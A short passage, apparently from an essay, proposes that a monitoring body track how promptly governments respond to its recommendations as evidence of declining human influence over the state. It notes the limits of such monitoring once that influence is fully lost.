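The monitor could also track how governments treated its reports. If ministers answered 80% of its recommendations on time in one year and 30% a decade later, that fall would be evidence that people were losing influence over the state. Copies of its data kept abroad would preserve the record if a government closed the monitor. But no monitor could reverse a complete loss of human influence, because the people who read its reports could no longer act on them.
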